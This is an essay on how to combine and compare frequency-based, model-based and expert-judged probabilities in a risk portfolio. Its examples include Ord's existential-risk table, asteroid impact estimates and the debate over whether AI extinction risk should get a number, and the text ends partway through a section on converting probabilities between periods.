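# Combining Expert-Judged, Model-Based and Frequency-Based Probabilities in One Risk Portfolio

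## Three kinds of probability and what it means to combine them

Governments, insurers and charitable funders have to divide money among dangers that have little in common. To do this, they draw up a risk portfolio, which is a set of risks assessed together, and give each risk a probability. These probabilities look the same on the page, but some come from counting past events, others from modelling how an event would unfold, and others from asking experts for their judgment.

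A much-quoted example is the table that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published in 2020 in *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future. Ord estimates how likely various dangers are to cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. By that he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. He gives about 1 in 10 to unaligned artificial intelligence (roughly, AI systems whose goals conflict with human values) and about 1 in 1,000,000 to asteroids and comets. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of such estimates, records every entry:

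| Source of existential catastrophe by 2120 | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| *Total natural risk* | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
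| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | about 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic (human-caused) risks | about 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 |
| *Total anthropogenic risk* | about 1 in 6 |
| *Total existential risk* | about 1 in 6 |

Ord revisited the numbers in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the climate risk had fallen and the nuclear risk had risen, and he saw no clear direction of change for pandemics or AI. He left the table unchanged because the entries are heavily rounded and none had "moved that far".

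### How Ord reached the AI and asteroid entries

The 10% figure for AI is the product of two probabilities. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. He said the 50% matched his own knowledge of the field and the typical view of AI experts and the public at the time. The 20% has less support, resting on his reasoning that the people trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely hard and are not very hopeful, so he could not see humanity's odds of coming through being better than 80%. He added that someone who put the whole risk at 2% would not be so far from his own view.

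The asteroid figure starts with objects that astronomers can count. Works in Progress' *Asteroid spotting* (2021) quotes a formula from a calculator set up by Imperial College London and Purdue University. The number of near-Earth objects wider than L kilometres is about 1,148 × L^−2.354, and each has about a 1.6 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. For objects wider than 10 kilometres, roughly the width of the one that killed off the dinosaurs, the formula gives about five objects and eight impacts per billion years, or about 1 in 1.2 million per century. The magazine prints 1 in 10,000 per century, which is about a hundred times higher than its own formula gives. Ord's figure for an average century, 1 in 1.5 million, is close to the corrected one. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, traces Ord's figure to the historical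 record of impacts of different sizes.

Astronomers think there are four asteroids of this size in near-Earth orbits. They believe they have found all four, and have plotted their paths. The chance of a hit in the next hundred years is therefore about 1 in 150 million, lower than in an average century.

The table's figure of 1 in 1,000,000 is 150 times higher, presumably in part because it covers comets as well as asteroids. Ord says the largest comets are about as likely to hit us as the largest asteroids were before the search, and they are much harder to spot. Asteroids a little under 10 kilometres wide may also add to the figure. The risk also depends on how an impact would affect people who might have stockpiled food or found a way to deflect the rock, which we can't learn from craters. Even the best-measured risk in the table therefore relies partly on a guess. Newberry, finding no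 scientific consensus, assumes at least a 1% chance that a 10-kilometre impact would end humanity.

### Ingredients more than types

A frequency-based probability comes from a record of how often an event has occurred. If a river has flooded a town five times in a hundred years, the chance of a flood next year is about 5%.

A model-based probability is calculated from a description of how the event would happen. For example, a homeowner whose cellar has never flooded estimates that a storm knocks out the power one year in ten and that her backup pump fails one time in twenty. She multiplies these to get a flood probability of 1 in 200 per year.

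An elicited probability comes from asking people for their degree of belief. For example, you ask a colleague how likely she is to change jobs this year, and she says 30%.

Few serious estimates are purely one kind. The 5% flood estimate holds next year only if the river still behaves as it used to, so somebody has to judge that the climate has not shifted and that nobody has paved over the fields upstream. The homeowner's pump-failure rate might come from a manufacturer's tests, or it might be her own guess. Ord's AI entry is structured like a very small model, but both its numbers are judgements. The same is true of his nuclear entry, which multiplies a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century by a 2% chance that such a war ends human potential, giving 1 in 1,000.

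Larger models can also depend on expert opinion. One in Aird's database, by the engineer Dave Denkenberger, estimates humanity's expected loss from nuclear war. Its yearly probability of war comes from earlier published work, and its damage estimates come from a survey that Denkenberger sent to 31 researchers, of whom seven answered, himself included. The result was a loss of about 0.29% of humanity's long-run potential per year. Anders Sandberg, another researcher on catastrophic risks, adapted the model and got 0.051%. For a 10% shortfall in world agriculture, the two versions gave 0.15% and 0.00023%, a difference of a factor of about 650. A reader who saw only one of these results, labelled "model-based", would not know how much of it was opinion.

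It therefore helps to ask which parts of an entry come from counts, which from calculations and which from judgment, because the weakest part usually limits how far the whole entry can be trusted.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

These ways of producing a number reflect an older disagreement about what the number means. *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* describes the frequency interpretation, in which the probability of an event is how often it occurs within a reference class, the set of cases one chooses to count. Under this interpretation, saying that a fair die has a 1 in 6 chance of showing a three means only that about a sixth of a long run of throws will show a three.

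The hard part is choosing the reference class. Ord argues that natural risks must be low because *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. He takes the record to show a natural risk below roughly 1 in 2,000 per century, provided the risk has not been growing. If we are worried about the collapse of civilisation instead, only the fifty or so centuries with cities and writing seem to count, and the same reasoning allows a risk of 2% per century. If we count only the time since the industrial revolution, it allows 50%. These estimates differ only because they rest on different assumptions about which part of the past resembles the future.

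On the degree-of-belief reading, often called Bayesian, a probability measures how strongly someone expects an event, given what they know. If you put an event at 10%, you should think £10 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it happens. This reading works for events that can happen only once, such as human extinction, but it allows two sensible people with the same evidence to assign different probabilities. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article by a data scientist, suggests treating such numbers as a kind of ranking. This is a fair warning against taking the digits too seriously, but it goes too far. If Ord's entries were only ranks, we could not call engineered pandemics thirty times as risky as nuclear war or add the entries up.

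The readings also differ less than they appear to. *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025) quotes the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who argues that any numerical probability, in science as much as in sport, is constructed from judgements and often doubtful assumptions. The quality of those assumptions varies. In his example, which appears in FlowingData's *Probability does not exist*, he feels more justified in calling a coin 50–50 when he has examined it and it bounces off a hard surface than when a shady character produces one and flips it lazily.

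Philosophers have not settled how to interpret probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* raises the possibility that the rival readings analyse several different concepts. But only the degree-of-belief reading covers every line of a table like Ord's, so anyone who puts asteroids and AI in one column has adopted that reading for both. Crater counts are still very good evidence for a belief about asteroids, but there is no comparable evidence for the AI entry.

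### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

A probability can express two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance variation, which remains even when you know how the process works, as with a fair die. The other is lack of knowledge. If you toss a coin and cover it without looking, your probability of heads is still 50%, although the coin has already landed.

The asteroid estimates show how much of a risk can be of the second sort. The estimate for large asteroids fell from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million, though no asteroid had changed course. Ord draws the same distinction for climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Extreme warming became less probable because scientists had learned more. Lower emissions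 also reduced the risk, but they did so by changing what was going to happen.

The distinction also affects the arithmetic. Two valleys might each have a 2% chance of flooding next year. In one, long records have established the annual rate at 2%. In the other, hydrologists think it equally likely that the true rate is 4% and that the valley cannot flood at all. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, in the first valley, and half of 1 − 0.96^30, or about 35%, in the second. Risks with the same one-year probability can therefore have different thirty-year probabilities. A cheap survey could also change the second valley's figure to 0% or 4%, but would barely change the first's.

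Ord's AI figure resembles the one for the second valley. He describes it as the average of a broad range of possible values, and says that big, uncertain risks could change most with a little more evidence.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% probability should happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. You can learn a good deal about how good a forecaster is by checking how often it rained across all the days when she gave a 1 in 6 chance of rain, but almost nothing from the fact that it rained on one of them.

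A useful rain forecaster needs both calibration and what statisticians call discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to wet days than to dry ones. In a town where it rains one day in six, a forecaster who says "1 in 6" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

Nobody can check Ord's table in this way. You would want several thousand comparable cases to test a set of 1-in-1,000 estimates, but the table has only three such entries, and each covers a hundred years. Ord has no track record to offer, so he gives his own sense of the error, writing in the caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird found that surprisingly confident for such a subject, and thought that even the order of magnitude might be in doubt for some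 entries. Aird's view seems right to me, given the rival estimates below.

### Comparing, pooling, adding and ranking

People use a table like this for four purposes, often in the same paragraph, and a number good enough for one may be useless for another.

Two risks can be compared only if their figures describe the same outcome over the same period. The chance of a supervolcanic eruption this century is about 1 in 200, but Ord's entry is 1 in 10,000 because humanity would survive most such eruptions. The 1 in 200 figure therefore shouldn't be compared with his AI estimate. The gap between the risks also has to be larger than the errors in the estimates. AI and asteroids differ by a factor of 100,000, so even large errors would not change their order. Environmental damage and natural pandemics differ by only a factor of ten. If each estimate could be off by a factor of three, their ranges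 would come close but not overlap, and Aird suspects that the environmental figure is too high.

Pooling means turning several probabilities for one event into a single probability. For AI, Aird's database includes a median of 5% from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, 50% from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, and 0.05% from James Fodor, who was replying directly to Ord. But the conference estimated extinction by 2100, while Fodor considered only one route to catastrophe, so an average of the three would not be the probability of any one event. Pooling also requires some account of how much the estimators relied on one another. Aird warns that many of them had probably seen each other's figures, and estimates that draw on the same sources should not be counted as independent.

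We add the probabilities of different risks to estimate how likely it is that at least one of them occurs. Ord thinks that existential risk this century would fall by about a tenth, or some 1.7 percentage points, if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. Adding a separate line for great-power war would count that risk twice, because the war does its damage by making other entries in the table more likely. In a sum, the same proportional error also matters more in a larger estimate. Ord's asteroid figure could be a thousand times too low and his total of about 1 in 6 would barely change, whereas an error of a factor of three in his AI figure would change it greatly.

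Ranking risks for action requires more information than other uses of these probabilities, but people tend to do it with the least. *Ranking of Potential Causes of Human Extinction*, from the natural catastrophe modelling firm Risk Frontiers, ranks risks using Ord's estimates but changes them. It replaces existential catastrophe with extinction and lowers the total natural risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. It also attributes the 80% chance of surviving advanced AI to experts in the field, though Ord inferred that figure himself. Even if the estimates were copied faithfully, a funder could not use them alone to decide where to put the next million dollars because, as Aird points out, they concern the size of the risks and not how tractable or neglected they are.

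Asteroids rank second from last among Ord's individual risks. Yet Newberry calculates that the roughly $600 million search for them cost about $31,600 per life saved in expectation. Newberry counts only impacts too small to threaten extinction and assumes a 1 in 20 chance that early warning averts the harm. Governments commonly value a life at around $9 million. Finding the few remaining asteroids would cost more, about $75,000 per life, because the search has already removed most of the risk it could.

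## Deciding whether an unprecedented risk should get a number

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that most people would take this for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Someone's probability of an AI catastrophe is known in slang as their P(doom). In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) suggested that people make up a number because the real question has too many parts to keep in their heads.

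The complaint applies to any disaster that has never happened, and whoever draws up a risk portfolio has to put something in the column.

### The case for one scale

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks an unprecedented risk should get a number even if the evidence is poor. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) compares the probability of heads in three cases. In the first, you know the coin is fair. In the second, you suspect it is biased but don't know which way. In the third, you know only that someone has sorted the outcomes of some process into two bins and called one of them "heads" without telling you which. The answer is 50% each time, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much you know about them. If you have to bet once, at fixed odds, the same bet is right in all three cases.

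People who avoid numbers still have to describe the risk, usually in words that readers interpret differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board. He expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and says "most people could die" if that happens. A planner can't tell whether he means a 5% chance or a 60% chance.

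Probability still enters the decision when the number is left out. Suppose a minister must decide whether developers may release powerful AI models openly. She expects a gain of 1 unit if the models stay controllable and a loss of 99 units if they don't. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if the chance of losing control is below 1%, so if she approves the releases, she is acting as though it is. But her approval shows only that she puts the chance below 1%, not what she thinks it is, and only if she was weighing expected gains against expected losses. She may instead think that the state has no right to forbid publication.

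Alexander's coin example also gives less support for putting a number on AI risk than it seems to, because AI lacks the example's symmetry. His mystery process deserves 50% because you don't know which bin has which label and so have no reason to favour either one. Alexander writes that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, but if the same person divided the future into "destroyed", "much the same" and "much better", they would say 1 in 3. He adds that nobody is that ignorant, since we all know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. His case therefore depends on whether people can weigh such considerations well enough for the resulting probability to be informative. His evidence that they can comes from forecasters whose questions, such as whether a president will be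 impeached, have answers within a few years.

Putting a number on the risk can also distract from a less well-supported number used with it. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reasons that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure is 0.001 times a world population of just over eight billion, so the 0.1% must mean 0.1 percentage points. Provided the total risk is at least 0.1%, its size doesn't affect the result, which depends instead on how much the mathematicians would reduce it. There is even less evidence about that than about the risk itself.

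### AI and ordinary causes of early death

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022) applies the one-scale view to its pseudonymous author's own life. He was a 23-year-old man in the UK, and British life tables gave him a 5.3% chance of dying from ordinary causes in the next thirty years. For AI, he used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area) will arrive. He multiplied its probabilities by 7.9%, the chance of catastrophe given AGI that he took from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The result was 3.7%, so AI made up 3.7/(3.7 + 5.3), or 41%, of his chance of dying by 2052. That made AI his most likely cause of death over that period, because no single ordinary cause accounts for more than a quarter of ordinary deaths.

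A commenter called nostalgebraist pointed out that the spreadsheet counted some AI deaths in years by which the author would already have died of something else, which makes the 41% slightly too high. Nostalgebraist also thought it was a mistake to count only deaths before 2052, because that makes sense only for someone who places no value on living past then. The author replied that dying young is worse, because someone who avoids being hit by a bus today may live another sixty years, while someone who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else.

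Another reader thought the chart was misleading because it put life tables, which count people who have died, beside an AI figure that tries to predict something that has never happened. The author disagreed. He replied that life tables are less certain than they look, because using them for the next thirty years assumes there will be no great medical advances, much worse pandemic or major war. He also argued that we have no reason to think a low-confidence number is too high rather than too low, since if we knew it was too high, we would lower it. The AI figure is noisier than the mortality figure, but it means the same thing and we can compare them.

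He is right about the life tables. His argument about noise works only if the AI estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, and his own first caveat contradicts this. He calls the numbers "plausibly biased pretty far upwards" because almost everyone he had seen make them was already inclined to take the risk seriously. By his own rule he should have used a lower figure, but he gave a personal guess of 25%, compared with Carlsmith's 7.9%.

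Even an unbiased estimate can be too noisy to rank a risk. If the 3.7% estimate could be ten times too high or ten times too low, AI's share of the author's early-death risk could range from about 7% to 87%. That range is too wide to show that AI is the largest risk.

Still, putting the risks on one numerical scale exposed a mistake that nobody could have shown by comparing "unlikely" with "quite unlikely". A reader added nuclear war, with a 0.39% chance each year of an exchange between the United States and Russia and a 50% chance that a given person in Britain would die in it. Over thirty years, the risk of death is 1 − (1 − 0.00195)^30, or about 5.7%, which is more than the risk from AI and more than that from all ordinary causes together. On those figures, the title of the author's post was wrong. He accepted the point and added a caveat.

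### What a government can justify

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think that such figures should stay out of public policy, though they don't mind if academics produce them or companies use them. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic, and that none works for extinction by AI.

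The forecaster could justify a number by pointing to similar cases. A car insurer can do this, and its estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which past drivers it counts. Similar cases are harder to find for political events, though the psychologist Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro belonged to wider classes, such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. People have compared AI extinction to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use any of these to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

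When a risk has no similar past cases, a tested theory could provide the basis for a number instead. Physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would darken the sky. People who model AI progress often assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is shakier, and even if correct, it would help predict when AGI will arrive but not whether people would control it.

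Without past cases or a theory, a probability can rest only on judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster, a person with a proven record in short-range forecasting, gave 0.38%.

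Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use track records to decide which forecasters to trust on rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, so she would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. Each answers a separate set of questions, with true probabilities evenly distributed between 0 and 100%. Each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. With a floor of ε, the gap between the forecasters' average scores is of the order of ε², and the number of forecasts needed to detect it above the noise grows as 1/ε⁴. For a 1% floor, that is about a hundred million forecasts.

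Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks. Their figure of a hundred million assumes that the forecasters answer different questions, 99% of which are too ordinary for the floor to matter. If both forecasters answered the same questions, with true probabilities evenly distributed below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Researchers could in principle run that test on rare accidents or market crashes. It still wouldn't show that the winner's skill carries over to AI, so it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection that a record of predicting elections gives us no reason to believe someone who announces that aliens will land next year.

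Their last premise, a political one, is that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that wants to stop companies from releasing open models owes them an explanation, and citing a forecaster's 10% estimate does not count as one.

### Unreliability cuts both ways

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that much of a forecast's value lies in how it changes. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and the second gives it 80%. If the attack happens, the first raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand, while the second raises theirs only to 10.2%. These forecasts show where the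 two people disagree and which nearer-term events would bring their estimates closer.

The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. Someone who sees a 1% chance of an attack, and would put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand if it happened, must already put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, at least. That is ten times what the sceptic claimed. This error supports Hickman's case better than the example itself does, because we could not have detected it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

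Her reply doesn't meet the demand for public justification, though. Numbers can clarify a disagreement even when neither side's figure is good enough to justify restricting anyone's freedom. The two camps are also closer than they sound, since Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasts of nearer milestones too, such as changes in the labour market.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a harder problem for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but if the evidence is too poor to support a forecast of catastrophe, it is unclear how it can support that claim. They also use the probability scale themselves. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times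 what they would call optimistic, which implies a threshold of about 0.015%.

They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions, so they examine reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk and set aside reasons they might underestimate it. This may be a good rule for licences and bans, but it is no reason to refuse funding for research, which restricts nobody. People whom a catastrophe would kill could also reasonably reject a policy of waiting for better evidence.

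In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their position and call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the matter. The astronomers published that estimate while the risk was still speculative, so a risk can be speculative in this sense and still deserve a number if there is a sound method for producing one.

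For AI, they want governments to prefer measures that help whichever view of the technology is right, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise favour a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience. A government can adopt these without agreeing on a probability, although it still has to decide how much to spend on them. With other measures, it can't avoid judging the probability. *AI as Normal Technology* concedes that promoting open models would help if AI is an ordinary technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends going ahead cautiously for now. The minister faced the same choice earlier. Unless liberty alone decides the matter, going ahead makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely enough.

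### The evidence behind a probability

The two camps are partly arguing about whether a single number can express both how likely something is and how much we know about it. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can calculate from symmetry, as with dice, or from many similar cases, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others. He thought people could still form estimates under uncertainty, that business consisted largely of acting on them, and that entrepreneurs earn profits for bearing what they cannot insure. His distinction is too sharp for sorting a portfolio, however, because most serious estimates mix counts with judgment.

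John Maynard Keynes drew a more useful distinction in *A Treatise on Probability*, published the same year, between a probability and the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence can raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. Alexander's fair coin and his mystery process have the same probability but very different weights. Alexander says that anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask him, which works in conversation but not for someone reading a table of risks.

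The weight of evidence behind a probability makes no difference to a single bet you must place now, but it matters a great deal if you can learn more first. Before staking £100 on a coin you suspect is biased, it is worth paying something for twenty practice tosses, which would be worthless if you knew the coin was fair.

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many people let the weight of evidence affect even a single bet. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one ball, and a winning bet pays £100.

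| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. If *b* is the probability of black, someone who prefers A to B for its better chance of winning must think *b* is less than 1/3. The chance of winning is 1 − *b* for C and 2/3 for D, so someone who prefers D to C for the same reason must think *b* is more than 1/3, and no value of *b* fits both choices.

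Defenders of single probabilities regard this as a mistake, because C and D are just A and B with yellow added as a winning colour, which shouldn't reverse anyone's preference. Ellsberg thought the choices could be reasonable, since A and D are the bets whose odds you know. To see why the disagreement matters for a portfolio, suppose that disaster strikes if the ball is red or black, and that a funder can remove one of the two dangers. Removing red leaves people safe on red or yellow, as in bet C, and removing black leaves them safe on black or yellow, as in bet D. A funder who prefers D to C would therefore pay more to remove the poorly measured risk than a well-measured one of the same estimated size.

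### Ranges, belief and plausibility

Imprecise probability allows for Ellsberg's choices by letting people hold a range of probabilities. Red gets 1/3, while black gets everything from 0 to 2/3. The ends of the range can be read as buying and selling prices. You would buy or sell a ticket that pays £100 on red for about £33. For the same ticket on black, a very cautious person would pay nothing and would sell only for £67 or more. This also answers the question, raised in the early-death comparison, of what a range of probabilities could be a distribution over. The range can be the set of probabilities that the evidence leaves open, without being a distribution over anything.

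Ranges grow quickly, in relative terms, when we multiply them. Ord multiplied 50% by 20% to get his 10% for AI. Someone willing to commit only to ranges of 30–70% and 5–40% for the same two steps would get a range of 1.5% to 28%. Both ends of a range also need reasons, or they are just guesses. And if the decision would change within the range, we need another rule to make it, such as judging each option by its worst case.

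In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends a related approach called evidence theory. It replaces the single probability with two quantities, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them represents ignorance.

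Lohn explains this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Your belief in a star is 1/6, because you know that one of the six sides has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because four sides have or could have one. Lohn writes this as the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] for star, no star and ignorance. To get a single probability, he divides the evidence for a star by the total evidence for and against, (1/6)/(1/6 + 2/6), which gives 1/3. That assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If you gave each hidden side an even chance of a star, you would get (1 + 1.5)/6, or about 42%. The belief and plausibility are the same under either assumption.

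This can show where people disagree about AI. In one study, a sceptical group put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn points out that both could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics would need to have much evidence against it, with a triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], while the concerned group would think it knew almost nothing either way, with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Nobody asked the groups, so we don't know whether they meant this. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

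These are good questions, but the arithmetic that follows is less dependable. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and combines their views as independent evidence. If both experts assign the remaining probability to ignorance, the combined belief is 32%. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, the combined belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts are still putting numbers on what they can't know. Plausibility is also a poor basis for ranking risks, because it is close to 100% for any danger about which there is little evidence of any kind. A list sorted by plausibility would tend to put the least-studied dangers at the top.

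### A test for choosing

It helps to first work out the probability at which the decision would change. Suppose a £20 million yearly programme would cut the risk of an AI-caused power grid collapse by 1%, and that such a collapse would cost £1 trillion. The programme's expected yearly saving is £10 billion (1% of £1 trillion) times the yearly probability of a collapse, so it breaks even when that probability is 0.2%.

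The next step is to ask what the evidence rules out. A single number is appropriate if it comes from a relevant record of past events, a tested model or people with a track record on similar questions, and if any remaining error is too small to move it across the break-even point. The asteroid estimates meet this standard for the chance of an impact, but not for the chance that an impact would end humanity.

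A range is appropriate if someone can support at least one end with a reason that a sceptic would have to answer. If the range for the grid collapse is 0.5% to 5% a year, the programme is worth buying whatever the exact figure. If it is 0.01% to 5%, the money may do more good spent on researching the probability, or on measures that also help against other causes of blackouts. The 1% cut in risk needs the same scrutiny because it moves the break-even point just as much. If the ends are only the lowest and highest opinions, as with the tournament figures on AI extinction, the entry should be labelled as a range of opinion because the truth may lie outside it.

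If nobody can defend either end of the probability range, it is better to describe a scenario than to give a number. The scenario should explain how the disaster would happen, which early signs would show that it had begun, and what would limit the damage. It should appear beside the numbered risks, with some funding of its own to monitor those signs. A blank in a spreadsheet counts as zero when someone adds up the column, and nobody in this dispute has defended an estimate of zero.

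## Making the estimates describe the same event, period and conditions

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and Ord's of about 10% are for different events over different periods. Hubinger's is the chance that AI kills every human within ten years, while Ord's is the chance that AI causes humanity to lose its long-term potential within a hundred years, which people could survive. Christiano's warning applies only if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

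Before comparing such estimates, an analyst has to establish what each one describes: how much harm counts as the event, how long the period is, which policies are in force and which cause the event is attributed to.

### Harm, policy and cause

The worse a disaster has to be before it counts, the less likely it is. Suppose that over the next five years a country has a 10% chance of an epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people, a 2% chance of one that kills at least 100,000 and a 0.1% chance of one that kills at least 10 million. Each figure is a correct probability of a deadly epidemic, under a different definition of "deadly". If a planner lists the 10% beside a 0.1% chance that an AI accident kills at least 10 million, epidemics look a hundred times as likely as AI accidents, although the two are equally likely to kill that many people.

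To convert an estimate from one death-toll threshold to another, you need to know how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. Records give a rough idea of this for floods and earthquakes. There are no such records for AI catastrophes, so getting an estimate for a new threshold usually requires asking the experts again.

Estimates also depend on assumptions about how people will respond to the danger. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% if developers carry on as they are and at 4% if governments require new safeguards. She thinks governments are 75% likely to require them, so her overall probability is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4%, or 8%. A colleague who agrees with her but reports only the probability without new safeguards will say 20%.

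A funder who wants to know how much the safeguards reduce the risk needs both of the expert's conditional estimates. The difference between them is 16 percentage points, twice her overall estimate of 8%. The overall estimate is low because she expects governments to act, so a government that took it as a reason to do nothing would face a risk she puts at 20%.

Many disasters have several causes. If criminals use an AI system to break into a water company's computers and cut off a city, a planner could file the event under AI, cyber attacks or loss of water. Any of these will do if the other two entries leave the event out. Otherwise, anyone adding up the entries will count it twice. A workable rule is to file the event under whatever started the chain, here the cyber attack, and to record AI's contribution in a note. If experts put the chance of the attack at 3% with today's AI and think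 it would be 2% without it, AI adds one percentage point.

### Converting between periods

If the risk stays the same from year to year, it is easy to convert an estimate to a different period. Let *p* be the chance that an event happens at least once in a period of length *t*. The chance that it doesn't happen is 1 − *p*. A longer period *T* contains *T/t* of these shorter periods, and to get through it safely you have to get through all of them, so

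p(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

For example, a 3% probability over two years becomes 1 − 0.97^2.5, or about 7.3%, over five years. Multiplying 3% by 2.5 gives 7.5%, which is close because the probability is small. This shortcut fails for larger probabilities. A 50% probability over two years becomes about 82% over five, but multiplying by 2.5 gives 125%.

The formula can also convert a probability per century into one per decade. Ord's 10% per century becomes 1 − 0.9^0.1, or about 1%, per decade, which would make his estimate for the next ten years appear to be a tenth of Hubinger's.

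But that comparison assumes every decade of the century is equally dangerous. If Ord thought all the danger fell in the coming decade, he would assign that decade the whole 10%, about the same probability as Hubinger would.

The asteroid YR4 had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 and no chance of hitting it in the first five of the eight years beforehand, because its orbit would not bring it here before 2032. Spreading the 2% evenly over those eight years would wrongly give about a 1.3% chance of an impact in the first five.

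When the risk changes from year to year, you have to multiply together the chances of getting through each year:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

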